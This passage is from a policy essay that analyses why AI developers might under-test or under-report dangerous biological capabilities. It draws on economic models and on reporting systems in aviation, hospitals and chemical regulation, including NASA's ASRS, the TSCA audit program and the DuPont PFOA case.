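One difficulty is that nobody knows in advance what response a finding will trigger. Anthropic points out that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and it is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A similar scale for biological findings would let a developer predict the response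 to its report, but it would also give the developer a threshold to stay just below.

### The ratchet effect

Economists call the problem of good information leading to tougher demands the ratchet effect. In a centrally planned economy, a factory that beats its production target this year may get a higher target next year, so its managers hold output down. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) analyzes this behavior when the planner cannot commit in advance to how it will revise the targets.

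An AI developer may have a similar reason to limit what it tests and reports. If it reports that its filters stop 99% of dangerous biological requests, officials may treat 99% as the minimum next year. If it pays for an eight-week laboratory trial of one model, they may expect one for every model. The most thorough developer would then be showing the government what to require, and paying for that work before other developers do.

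An official may sincerely promise not to use a report this way but cannot bind a successor, a legislature or another agency. The export controls came ten days after the executive order that set up voluntary vetting. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a result has to consider how any part of the government might use it, including parts that made no promise.

The comparison with factories is imperfect. A planner who raises a target merely because a factory did well wastes useful output, but officials collect these reports so that they can tighten the rules on a model that can help make a pathogen. If officials promised never to act on a finding, developers might write very frank reports that protected nobody. Officials could more sensibly promise to give notice before acting, where time allows, and to apply the same rule to competing models with the same capability.

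Later regulation can also work in a developer's favor. A rule requiring every developer to run laboratory trials costs little to a company that already runs them and a good deal to its rivals. Developers that share evidence can also influence how officials write the rules. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government while officials developed the June executive order.

Disclosure doesn't reliably prevent regulation, though. Suijs et al. (2019) note that hedge funds became more transparent and still failed to avert new rules in the United States and Europe. A developer that reports in the hope of avoiding regulation will probably be disappointed. A better reason to report is to build trust, because officials who have found a company's past reports accurate may be more willing to hear its explanation before they order a shutdown.

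### When full reporting pays

A developer that cares only about its own costs should report fully if

*dL + rR < qF + B*

The left side is the expected cost of a full report. *L* is the cost if plaintiffs use the report in litigation, and *d* is the chance that they do. *R* is the cost of new restrictions, and *r* is the chance that the report leads to them. The right side is the expected cost of a thin report, where *F* is the penalty for a misstatement and *q* is the chance that the authorities prove one. *B* covers the other bad consequences a thin report might have, such as lost trust, hostile follow-up questions and higher damages if the omission is discovered.

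Each term should count only what the choice of report changes. Plaintiffs can get the underlying trial data through discovery in either case, so *d* is smaller than the chance of a lawsuit. *r* leaves out restrictions that officials would have imposed anyway.

These numbers are illustrations rather than estimates. Let *d* be 0.05 and *L* be $200 million, so the expected litigation cost is $10 million. Let *r* be 0.1 and *R* be $50 million, which adds $5 million. A full report then costs the developer $15 million on average.

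| Assumptions about the thin report | Expected cost of the full report | Expected cost of the thin report | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.2, *F* = $1 million, *B* = 0 | $15 million | $0.2 million | Thin |
| *q* = 0.2, *F* = 3% of $20 billion turnover ($600 million), *B* = 0 | $15 million | $120 million | Full |
| True but uninformative: *q* = 0.001, *F* = $600 million, *B* = 0 | $15 million | $0.6 million | Thin |
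| The same, with a 3% chance of $500 million in extra damages (*B* = $15 million) | $15 million | $15.6 million | Full, narrowly |

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is too small to change the developer's decision. Even if the state were certain to prove a misstatement, the thin report would cost $1 million and the full one $15 million. Under the European maximum of 3% of turnover, the full report would cost less once the chance of proof exceeded 2.5%.

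That large fine deters only reports that break the law. If a lawyer writes a true but uninformative summary, *q* falls almost to zero, and doubling the fine to $1.2 billion raises the expected cost from $0.6 million to only $1.2 million. The fine would have to exceed $15 billion, three quarters of the company's turnover, to make full reporting the cheaper choice at that value of *q*.

Officials can do more by raising *q* than by raising *F*. The EU's penalty for incomplete information raises *q*, and so does asking precise questions. A company can lawfully omit its virologists' opinions from a general summary, but if an official asks what the virologists concluded, it has to answer, refuse or lie.

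The risk of extra damages also favors a full report, since a jury may award more if it sees a bland filing beside an alarming test result. In the last row of the table, a 3% chance of extra damages is enough to reverse the decision. Developers with good safeguards have the most to gain from candor, because a full record also helps their defense.

Real managers do not weigh all these costs equally. A release delay would hurt next month's revenue, while a lawsuit might take years and be left to their successors. Managers may therefore give *R* more weight than *L*, even though *L* is larger in this example.

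The formula also leaves out the public's benefit. An early warning might save thousands of lives without saving the developer any money, so a company that applies the formula correctly can still report far less than society would want.

### Reporting a violation and reporting a danger

Economists have studied a simpler decision, in which someone who has caused harm chooses whether to confess. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show that a reduced penalty can make confession worthwhile without encouraging the harm. Suppose a violator has a 20% chance of being caught and fined $1 million, which is an expected penalty of $200,000. If the authorities charge people who come forward $200,000 or slightly less, violators will confess, and causing harm will be about as costly as before. The authorities no longer have to investigate those who confess,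 and violators pay a known amount instead of risking the full fine.

This solution doesn't transfer easily to biological findings. A developer whose model gives novices substantial uplift may not have broken any rule, in which case officials have no penalty to reduce. The prospect of lawsuits and restrictions deters the developer, and the state office that receives its filing controls neither the courts nor the federal agency that issues export controls.

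Kaplow and Shavell also consider violations of differing severity, which is closer to the problem of a minimal filing. Someone who has done serious harm can confess to something minor. To prevent this, the authorities have to examine some of the people who report little or nothing, and punish those who lied with penalties greater than what they saved by lying. An office that follows up only on alarming AI reports gives developers a reason to play down risks, so it should also check a sample of the reassuring ones. California and New York have not given their reporting offices the power to test models themselves, so these offices would need help from federal or private evaluators.

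Kaplow and Shavell observe that, in practice, the reward for confessing often seems too weak. Some people also underestimate the penalty, do not realize that they did anything wrong, or know that the authorities are unlikely to find out. The last reason for not confessing fits biological testing well, since a test score normally stays inside the company unless an employee leaks it or a court orders its release.

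Their model assumes that people know what they have done. A developer doesn't know what its model can do until someone tests it, and testing creates a risk for the company. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) examines this problem for companies that have to investigate their own pollution before they can fix it. An investigation leaves written records and may prompt a whistleblower to come forward, so it makes violations easier for a regulator to find.

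Their example is the Coors Brewing Company, which reviewed its operations in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was causing harmful and illegal ethanol emissions. The state would never have known about the violations without the company's review, but it sought more than $1 million in fines based on Coors' own disclosure. Other companies could see that disclosing the violations had exposed Coors to these fines.

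Pfaff and Sanchirico show that ordinary fines lead companies to investigate too little. They prefer to fine a company more for the same harm if it never investigated. In one of their examples, the regulator has a 30% chance of finding a violation if the company has investigated and a 15% chance if it has not. For a violation that did $3 million of harm, the fine would then be $10 million for a company that had investigated and $20 million for one that had not. Both would expect to pay $3 million, so investigating would no longer raise the expected fine.

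A regulator can rarely see how hard a company looked for problems, so they suggest basing fines on things it can see. The regulator could reduce the fine if the company disclosed the violation or if the company's own audit documents helped inspectors find it. It could increase the fine for a problem that the company would have fixed had it known. This last idea suits AI quite well. If an affordable trial would have shown that a model needed a filter, and the developer would then have added one, the developer should pay a larger fine for having skipped the trial.

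Pfaff and Sanchirico acknowledge that when disclosure is rewarded, a company may report its less serious problems to draw attention away from the worst. An AI developer could, for example, report a moderately worrying score on a set of biology questions but not a much worse laboratory result.

### Tests that a developer can skip

Requiring companies to disclose everything they learn about their products' risks can leave the public knowing less. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) reach this result in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, using a model in which a company can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, the company can publish good results and withhold bad ones. Customers are suspicious of a company that publishes nothing, but they cannot tell whether it is hiding a bad result or never ran a test. Under mandatory disclosure, a bad result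 becomes public and reduces sales, so the company has less reason to test.

To see how this affects the decision to test, suppose a company will earn $100 million if customers learn that its product is safe and $20 million if they learn that it is dangerous, and the two results are equally likely.

| | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings without a test | $50 million | $40 million, because customers suspect a hidden result |
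| Earnings after a good result | $100 million | $100 million |
| Earnings after a bad result | $20 million | $40 million, because the company stays silent |
| Average earnings with a test | $60 million | $70 million |
| Value of testing | $10 million | $30 million |

A test that costs $20 million is worth running only if the company is free to hide the result. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information companies have but gives them less reason to acquire it. The same is true if companies are liable only for carelessness. Under strict liability, where a company pays for harm even if it was careful, the two rules have the same effect in the basic model, because customers expect full compensation and don't need to know the risk.

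An AI developer probably has less to gain from a good test result than this imaginary company. Most customers buy a model to write code or documents, and few would pay more for one that cannot help someone make a virus. The victims of a biological attack would mostly be strangers to the developer, and no developer could compensate everyone harmed by a pandemic. Even strict liability would therefore give a developer too little reason to find out whether its model is dangerous.

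Some biological testing is already in effect mandatory. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess the risk, and the state laws hold large developers to the safety frameworks they publish. But a developer can still stop testing at many points before it learns something unwelcome. It could decide not to repeat an inconclusive trial with more people, not to recruit trained biologists, or not to finish testing a model it has shelved.

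Repeating a trial is the most important of these. The Active Site trial left open whether AI help made success less likely or more than twice as likely. A developer with a result like that can truthfully report that the evidence is inconclusive for as long as it avoids a larger trial. If it pays for one, it may find a clear danger and have to report it.

Avoiding a test gives a developer only partial protection in court. A negligence claim can rest on what a careful company would have discovered, so the families in the earlier example could argue that the developer should have run the trial. But punitive damages usually depend on what managers actually knew, and a company that never ran the test has no alarming result for a plaintiff to find.

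Developers do run and support tests that could embarrass them. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the Active Site trial, whose organizers published its results in full. Companies need such evidence to design their filters, and many of their scientists want to know the answer. The trial also let participants use models from three companies, so a bad result would not have singled out any one company, which may make joint research easier to approve. The theory explains why a developer might avoid a test, but nobody outside the companies knows how many biological tests they have decided not to run.

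Polinsky and Shavell write that if a government could perfectly control what companies investigate, it should also make them disclose the results. In practice, testing rules have large gaps, so requiring the tests by law is only a partial remedy. They note that American bicycle makers had to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and did not have to test how long the brake cables would last. Mattress makers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke was toxic.

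A law that required only "an uplift trial" would have similar gaps. A developer could comply by recruiting 20 novices for an afternoon and reporting that AI made no significant difference. Even the much larger Active Site trial would probably have missed a doubling in the odds of success. A useful rule would have to specify the participants' training, the trial's statistical power, how long participants could use the model, and whether the model's safeguards were on. Officials would have to keep revising the rule as models improved. Time is also a problem, because Active Site's laboratory work took eight weeks, twice the 20 business days of access that the EU's Code recommends for outside evaluators.

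Required testing would still help. A developer that has to run a basic set of tests cannot avoid learning the results, and it doesn't fall behind its rivals by testing, because they have to run the same tests. For larger, more open-ended studies, it would be better for government scientists or an independent laboratory to choose the questions and run the trials, so that a company could not prevent a study because it feared the results. However, they would need access to the models without safeguards, which a developer can refuse under the current federal scheme.

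## Immunity and independent recipients: aviation and medicine

A pilot who has descended too low faces a smaller version of the developer's problem, because the regulator could learn from an honest account but can also suspend the pilot's license. Since the 1970s, American aviation has handled this conflict by sending the report to an agency that cannot punish anyone. US hospitals have relied more on a legal privilege. Both fields have decades of experience, but neither has run an experiment that would show which protection makes people frank.

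### Why pilots distrusted the FAA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in northern Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on confidential reporting, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. The United pilots told their company, which warned its other pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

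The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the safety rules and penalizes people who break them, opened a reporting program the following spring. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the agency would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved in a violation if any of them reported it within five days. The waiver did not cover accidents, crimes, reckless operation, gross negligence or willful misconduct. Reports went to FAA headquarters, and people could tick a box to request anonymity "to the extent permitted by law".

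Most aviation organizations opposed the program anyway. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces their distrust to an earlier FAA study of near collisions. Pilots and others who had supplied information for it came to believe the agency had manipulated some of the data and left out the rest. They expected the FAA to protect its own policies, whatever it promised about penalties.

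A later episode suggests they had a point. After the government fired most of the country's air traffic controllers in 1981, the FAA cited a falling number of near-collision reports as evidence that flying was as safe as before. A consumer group used the Freedom of Information Act to get pilots' raw reports from three of the agency's nine regions and found that many were missing from the database. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, a report for Congress, records that the FAA then raised its 1984 count from 299 to 589. The group discovered the omissions only because it could request the raw reports, and the records exemptions for AI filings would prevent such requests.

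### How the NASA system works

Because of the industry's misgivings, the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA does aviation research but has no power to discipline pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, and the FAA paid most of the cost. Eisenbraun reports that the main pilots' and controllers' organizations agreed to recommend it to their members after winning some changes, including the removal of airline names from the database.

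A report goes through these steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes what happened on a form. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate identification strip.
2. A screener checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA sends it, with the name still attached, to the Justice Department or the National Transportation Safety Board, and to the FAA.
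3. An analyst with experience in the relevant kind of work reads every other report and may telephone the reporter with questions. In 1979 analysts wanted to call back about 16% of reporters and reached about 70% of those.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter as proof of filing. It keeps no copy. Staff delete any other names or details that could identify the people involved.
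5. The anonymous version becomes available for research. If it describes an urgent hazard, NASA sends an alert to the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

Eisenbraun describes a moonless night in Las Vegas when a controller directed a pilot toward the airport and cleared him to descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before he learned that it was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received a similar report, so it alerted the FAA. The FAA then changed the procedure, which required knowing the airport but not the pilot's name.

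The FAA also gives reporters two kinds of legal protection. One is a use limitation, which bars the agency from using a report, or information derived from it, in an enforcement action unless it concerns a crime or an accident. The other is a waiver of penalties when the FAA learns of the violation from another source, such as radar. Under the current terms in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency can still record a violation but will not fine the person or suspend their certificate if:

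- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they filed within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The aviation deadline runs from when a pilot knew or should have known of a mistake, so a pilot who could easily have noticed it cannot extend the deadline by claiming to have noticed it later. California's deadline for incident reports runs only from discovery, and "should have known" would be a useful addition.

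The waiver used to be broader. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it. He told Congress that over two years it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots, while the agency completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule. Pilots' groups objected strongly, and the two sides compromised. Since July 1979 the waiver has covered only the person who files, rather than everyone involved, and people with a recent violation can't use it.

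The system has kept growing. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total at more than 2.3 million reports and says the system generally receives over 10,000 a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots and 1,302 from flight attendants. NASA issued 36 alerts that month.

A large number of reports doesn't prove that they are candid. The FAA warns that some people may file to reduce their blame for a violation, although it thinks this is becoming less common. NASA's analysts cannot check an account with anyone except the reporter. But there is some evidence of candor. Reynard, then the system's director, found in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people admitted human errors in more than 70% of reports. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, about 42% of reports don't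 involve broken rules, so a wish to avoid penalties cannot explain them.

### Denmark's before-and-after case

Danish air traffic controllers rarely reported their mistakes before 2001. They feared prosecution or discipline, and journalists could obtain reports under the country's freedom of information law. In 2000 the head of the controllers' association explained these obstacles on national television. Parliament passed a new law the following year.

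The law made reporting compulsory. A controller who reported an incident within 72 hours could not be punished for it, unless it involved an accident, sabotage or negligence caused by alcohol or drugs. The law kept the reporter's identity secret and made it an offense to reveal it. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by the Global Aviation Information Network, states that reports in air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

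No plausible growth in traffic could explain a sixtyfold increase, so the reform almost certainly changed behavior. It is much harder to tell which part of the reform did so, because Parliament simultaneously removed the penalty for honest reporters, added one for people who failed to report, and kept journalists from seeing the reports. Controllers also heard a great deal about the new system when it opened. There was no comparison group, and 15 reports is such a low starting point that almost any serious effort might have multiplied it. Many of the new reports probably described minor events that nobody would have written up before. The counts also don't show how frank the reports were.

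Denmark combined a duty to report with immunity, which is the most interesting detail for AI. The American state laws require reporting but provide no immunity, while ASRS offers immunity for voluntary reports.

### The privilege for patient safety work

An AI developer files reports as a company with lawyers, which makes it more like a hospital than like a pilot, who reports as an individual. Congress gave hospitals a federal privilege in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005.

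Under the act, a hospital can work with a patient safety organization, which collects reports from many hospitals and advises them on preventing harm. These organizations must meet federal criteria but are not regulators. Material that a hospital prepares for its patient safety organization and reports to it becomes "patient safety work product". With narrow exceptions, litigants cannot obtain this material in state or federal court, and the government can fine people who disclose it improperly.

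The privilege protects analysis but not the underlying facts. If a nurse gives a patient ten times the correct dose, the family can obtain the medical chart and question the nurse under oath, but they cannot obtain the report in which the hospital told its patient safety organization why the error happened. Putting a copy of the chart in that report does not protect the original, and information the hospital keeps separately for another purpose is also unprotected.

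This line is hard to apply when state law also requires a hospital to record its mistakes. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the family of a woman who had suffered a severe neurological injury sued and asked for the hospital's reports of adverse incidents. Florida's constitution has given patients a right to such records since 2004. The hospital argued that the reports were privileged because it had placed them in its patient safety system. The Florida Supreme Court held that records the state requires a hospital to create or keep are not patient safety work product, even if the hospital stores them in that system, and that the federal act does not override the state constitution.

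Kentucky's highest court had also limited the privilege in *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), but two years later it gave more protection to hospitals that meet their state reporting duties separately. A federal appeals court read the privilege more broadly in *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024), rejecting the argument that a document is privileged only if patient safety was its sole purpose. Twelve years after the act passed, a hospital lawyer in Florida could not have promised a doctor that an incident report would stay private, and whether a report stays private may still depend on which court hears the case.

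A similar privilege for AI would face the same problem. Under the reasoning in *Charles*, it would not cover the quarterly summary, because SB 53 requires that summary. It probably would not cover trial scores either, because a developer also needs them to decide whether to release a model. It might cover the two virologists' written opinions if the developer had asked for them specifically to send to a safety organization. That would protect the judgments lawyers are most likely to cut, but the state office would still receive only the unprotected summary unless the law let the safety organization share the opinions with it.

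### Harm that hospitals did not record

Legal protection has not led hospitals to record most of their mistakes. The inspector general of the US health department reviewed the care of a sample of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008, then asked the hospitals which harmful events their reporting systems had captured. All the hospitals had such systems, but *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) reported that they had captured 14% of the events.

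Hospital administrators' main explanation for the missing reports was that staff had not regarded the events as something to report, not that staff feared lawsuits. They gave this explanation for 62% of the events and said another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had missed this time. Of the 40 reported events in the reviewers' sample, hospitals had investigated 28 and changed a policy or practice after five.

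This finding is weaker evidence about the 2005 act than people often suppose, because the regulations implementing the privilege did not take effect until January 2009. But most states already protected medical peer review, so hospital staff had some legal protection. The administrators' explanations may also be too favorable to their hospitals, since "we did not think it was reportable" is easier to say than "we were afraid".

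The inspector general studied the question again using patients who left hospital in October 2018, when the privilege had been available for almost a decade. The 2025 report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that hospitals captured half of these events, up from 14%, but it also counted events that hospitals had found through other kinds of monitoring, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Software that searches medical records may explain more of the improvement than staff feeling safer. The inspector general also found, in a 2019 study, that only 59% of general hospitals treating Medicare patients worked with a patient safety organization.

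One weakness is that the privilege belongs mainly to the institution. It helps a hospital that fears a lawsuit, but does little for a nurse who fears her supervisor or has no time to fill in a form. An evaluator at an AI company who thinks a model is dangerous may have the same difficulty, because protecting the company's filing from a court would not make it easier for her to contradict the executive who wants to release the model.

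### Separating the protections

The reporting systems differed in who received the reports and what reporters were promised, so comparing them gives some idea of what matters.

| System | Protection from penalties | Who received the reports | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA near-collision program, 1968–71 | Immunity, which the FAA ended on 31 December 1971 | FAA | Reports fell sharply after immunity ended, according to industry testimony |
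| FAA program, 1975 | Waiver for everyone involved | FAA | Most aviation groups opposed it |
| ASRS, 1976–79 | Waiver for everyone involved | NASA, which removed names | Reports rose about tenfold, according to industry testimony |
| ASRS since July 1979 | Waiver for the reporter only, with more conditions | NASA, which removes names | Reports grew to 32,000 a year by 1997 and over 10,000 in a typical month now |
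| Danish air traffic control, 2001 | Immunity, plus a duty to report | No outside body like NASA | From about 15 reports a year to more than 900 |
| US hospitals, 2008 | Mostly state peer-review privileges | The hospital itself | Systems captured 14% of harm |

The change from 1975 to 1976 is the most informative because the waiver stayed almost the same and so cannot explain why reporting rose sharply. In 1976, NASA began receiving the reports and removing the names. Both changes came at once, along with the support of the pilots' and controllers' organizations, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of an independent recipient from that of anonymity. The tenfold figure also needs caution because Eisenbraun took it, and the claim about the near-collision program, from a 1979 hearing at which witnesses were defending immunity. But NASA's figures confirm that the new system was busy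 from the start. *NASA aviation safety reporting system* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) counted 1,464 reports in the system's first quarter.

The evidence on whether reporting systems need immunity is mixed. The near-collision program suggests that removing immunity can destroy a reporting system, at least when the regulator receives the reports. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* confirms when the immunity ended but gives no counts of reports. But narrowing the ASRS waiver in 1979 didn't stop the growth in reports that *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) describes. More flights and better publicity may have hidden some loss of reports, and pilots still had a waiver. No one has tested an independent recipient with no waiver. Reynard thought such a system might work, but considered it essential to limit how the reports could be used.

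Nobody has isolated the effect of showing people that their reports are useful. NASA sends every reporter a thank-you letter and its latest newsletter, and its staff believe that people would stop reporting without such feedback. That seems likely, though it is still the judgment of people who run reporting systems. A nurse who saw only five changes follow from 40 reports might well stop submitting them.

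### Many pilots and few developers

ASRS can keep a pilot anonymous because thousands of others fly similar aircraft on the same day. Only a few companies build frontier models, and the details of a biological finding would soon reveal which one was responsible. If a summary mentioned a model due for release in September and an eight-week trial with novices, anyone who followed the industry could guess the developer. Staff could remove the model, the date and the test, but officials would then have nothing to act on. NASA can delete a pilot's name and still identify the airport where the danger is, whereas identifying a dangerous AI model also identifies its developer.

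Aviation and AI reporting also differ in who pays for the correction. After the Las Vegas report, the FAA changed a procedure, which cost the pilot nothing. Under the 1975 program, the FAA had reserved the right to take corrective action even when it waived penalties, and few pilots would have objected. When a developer reports that a model may help novices make a virus, the obvious correction is to delay the release or restrict the model. Waiving fines would not compensate the company for the resulting losses.

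Lawsuits are also a larger threat to developers than to most pilots. Reynard observes that nearly all aviation incidents end without legal liability, so a pilot's main risk is a penalty from the FAA, which the agency can waive. The FAA cannot waive a passenger's right to sue, and ASRS gives no protection once an accident has happened. California could likewise promise not to penalize a developer for a candid summary, but the families in the earlier example could still use the summary in court. The condition that a violation be inadvertent, as when a pilot drifts off course, also fits developers poorly, because releasing a model after an alarming test is a deliberate choice.

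*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examined nine American industries and found few reporting systems that tried both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible for them, because the two aims usually require opposite designs. People who fear a fine will not volunteer a mistake to the agency that issues it. New York's arrangement, in which DIGIT must consider passing reports to the Attorney General, resembles the FAA's 1975 program but lacks the waiver that was that program's main attraction. New York can compel reports, whereas the FAA's program was voluntary, but Reynard warns that compulsory reports tend to be superficial.

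Individual reporting would carry over better to AI. NASA says its reports come from individuals, not businesses, and an AI evaluator could in principle write to an independent scientific body. An expert there could phone her, ask what the scores meant and learn that two virologists had been alarmed. Her employer could easily identify her, since only a dozen people at the company might have seen the results. She would also risk her job rather than a license, and a regulator's waiver cannot protect her from her employer. Still, she could say what she thought without a company lawyer editing her report.

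Developers could also copy the way ASRS shares warnings, which addresses the failure before the TWA crash, when one airline knew about a danger and the others did not. Suppose a company discovers that its standard question set greatly underestimates how much a model helps with virus production, because people learn more from uploading photographs of their cell cultures than from asking questions. Other developers using the same questions need to know. An independent body could warn them without naming the company, as NASA does without naming the pilots who report to it, because a flaw in a shared test does not reveal who found it.

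## Penalties and amnesties: chemicals, vehicles and biological laboratories

Pilots and hospital staff mostly report things that have already gone wrong, while an AI developer may have only a worrying test result to report. The closest legal parallel is in the chemical industry. Since 1977, section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act has required companies to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The duty applies even if the chemical has not harmed anyone.

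The EPA reads this duty broadly. Its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that preliminary data count and that the evidence need not be conclusive. The more serious the effect, the less it matters how many people are exposed. A company that finds a significant increase in tumors in an animal study should report it without further evaluation, even if the chemical is still in development and the company believes nobody has been exposed to it. Under a similar rule for AI, the developer in the earlier example would have to report its March result whether or not it released the model.

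The EPA found that some companies had weighed alarming results against their other evidence and concluded that they had nothing to report. A toxicologist might have defended many of those decisions, just as a statistician could defend leaving the secondary results out of a summary of the Active Site trial. The companies complained that the agency had changed its interpretation, and that heavy penalties for late reports discouraged them from searching their old files. At the time the act allowed penalties of up to $25,000 per violation per day, so reporting a study a year late could in theory cost a company about $9 million.

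### The 1991 audit program

The EPA denied changing its interpretation. But it wanted the old studies, so in February 1991 it offered companies a one-time deal:

- The company would pay $15,000 for each overdue study of effects in people and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million.
- It would accept that every study it handed over was a violation, and give up its right to a hearing.
- A company official would certify that the final report was true, accurate and complete.
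- The EPA would waive further penalties for reporting those studies late, but could still seek its normal penalties for anything the company left out.

Under the original terms, companies had three months to register and about six more to search their files. In April, the EPA allowed extensions for companies with large volumes of records and urged them to send studies as they found them.

About 120 companies joined and handed over more than 10,000 studies and reports. The EPA eventually collected roughly $22 million in penalties. *Toxic Substances*, a history by former EPA managers (Auer, Kover and colleagues, 2016), puts the number of substantial-risk reports since 1977 at over 20,000. If that total includes the audit program, the program produced about half of the reports from nearly four decades.

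Companies should have sent the reportable studies as soon as they had them, so ordinary reporting before 1991 must have missed a great deal. But the backlog is a poor measure of how much danger companies had hidden. A company reached the $1 million cap at 167 animal studies, and every further study was free, so a large company had every reason to include doubtful studies rather than argue about them. The figure may also be too low, because it leaves out companies that did not join and any studies that participants overlooked or withheld.

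The low penalty worked because companies that stayed out risked a much larger one, and the EPA warned that it would actively pursue them. The EPA later capped penalties in a settlement with Hewlett-Packard, which agreed to audit its own facilities. According to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*, the company submitted nine substantial-risk reports, each of which would otherwise have been a million-dollar case. If being caught normally cost $1 million, paying $6,000 made sense for any study that the EPA had more than a 0.6% chance of finding.

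The program also suggests that the fear of lawsuits does not stop all disclosure when the regulator's threat is credible and the penalty for coming forward is low. The agreement settled only the EPA's own claims about late reporting, so an injured worker could still sue and use the studies as evidence. Health and safety studies also have less protection from public disclosure than other business information. Many companies came forward anyway, though they may have held back the studies that exposed them to the largest claims.

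A temporary offer has an advantage over a permanent one, because companies that could always report late for $6,000 could wait until someone was about to find the study. The EPA also treated each disclosed study as a prior violation in any later case under section 8(e), so a company that went back to filing late would face higher penalties.

### What happened to the reports

Some of the reports had large effects. In the late 1990s, substantial-risk notices alerted the EPA to PFOS, a chemical in stain repellents. Auer and colleagues describe new studies that had found PFOS caused serious effects in animals, persisted in the environment, and was present in people and wildlife around the world. After discussions with the agency, the American manufacturer stopped making it. The EPA then restricted about 270 related chemicals.

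Officials neglected many later reports. The Intercept (2021) reported that the EPA had entered recent substantial-risk notices only in an internal database that was hard to search. One of the agency's scientists said that little or perhaps none of this information had reached its chemical assessments, and thought that some assessments were probably wrong as a result. The agency had also stopped publishing the notices. An advocacy group for public employees sued. According to PEER's *EPA Belatedly Posts Industry Chemical Safety Warnings* (2022), the EPA then posted at least some of the more than 1,300 reports it had received since 2019.

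Secrecy claims made the public versions less useful, because a toxicologist outside the EPA can do little with a tumor study of an unnamed substance. According to an advocacy release published by Common Dreams (2010), which cites the EPA, companies claimed secrecy for the identities of more than 40% of the chemicals in reports filed in fiscal years 2006 to 2009. When the EPA reviewed such claims, it found that they did not qualify for protection, but it reviewed an average of only 14 secrecy claims a year out of thousands filed under the act.

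### A duty to report without a duty to test

Section 8(e) covers only what a company learns, and the act's rules for new chemicals have a similar gap. A company must notify the EPA before making a new chemical and include any health data it has, but it usually does not have to run tests.

In *To Test or Not to Test*, a history of the act, Creager (2021) argues that this arrangement gave companies a powerful reason not to test, or not to report their findings. A test for whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria cost only $1,000 to $2,000, and chemical companies already used such tests widely before the act passed. Yet a congressional analyst told senators in 1983 that only 17% of new-chemical notices contained mutation data. Most had no toxicity information, although more than 90% included required details such as the chemical's identity and expected production volume. The analyst did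 not think cost explained the missing data.

This is the best real-world evidence for the theory that a duty to disclose can discourage testing. But as Creager acknowledges, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company never ran a test or ran one and withheld the result. Drug makers, by comparison, must show regulators that a product is safe. They routinely test whether compounds cause mutations and usually drop those that test positive. Creager cites a study in which 7% of marketed drugs tested positive, against 20% of commercial chemicals. Drugs and industrial chemicals differ in many other ways, so the testing rule may explain only part of the gap.

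### DuPont and PFOA

The audit program did not get companies to report everything. DuPont used PFOA, a relative of PFOS, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. The EPA alleged that DuPont had learned by 1981 that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her fetus, and that the company later found the chemical in local drinking water. Under the audit program, DuPont would have paid at most $15,000 for each overdue study. The EPA still did not receive the pregnancy data until 2001, when a lawyer suing the company sent the agency documents he had obtained in discovery.

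In December 2005, DuPont settled with the EPA, agreeing to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. Seven of the eight alleged violations concerned a failure to report data on PFOA over two decades, according to HealthDay's *EPA Fines DuPont $16.5M for Teflon Cover-Up* (2005). A copy of the EPA's case record published by AI Analytics shows that four of the eight rested on information the agency obtained after it had begun its case. DuPont did not admit liability. A spokesperson said the company had interpreted the reporting duty differently from the EPA, according to the trade report *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005).

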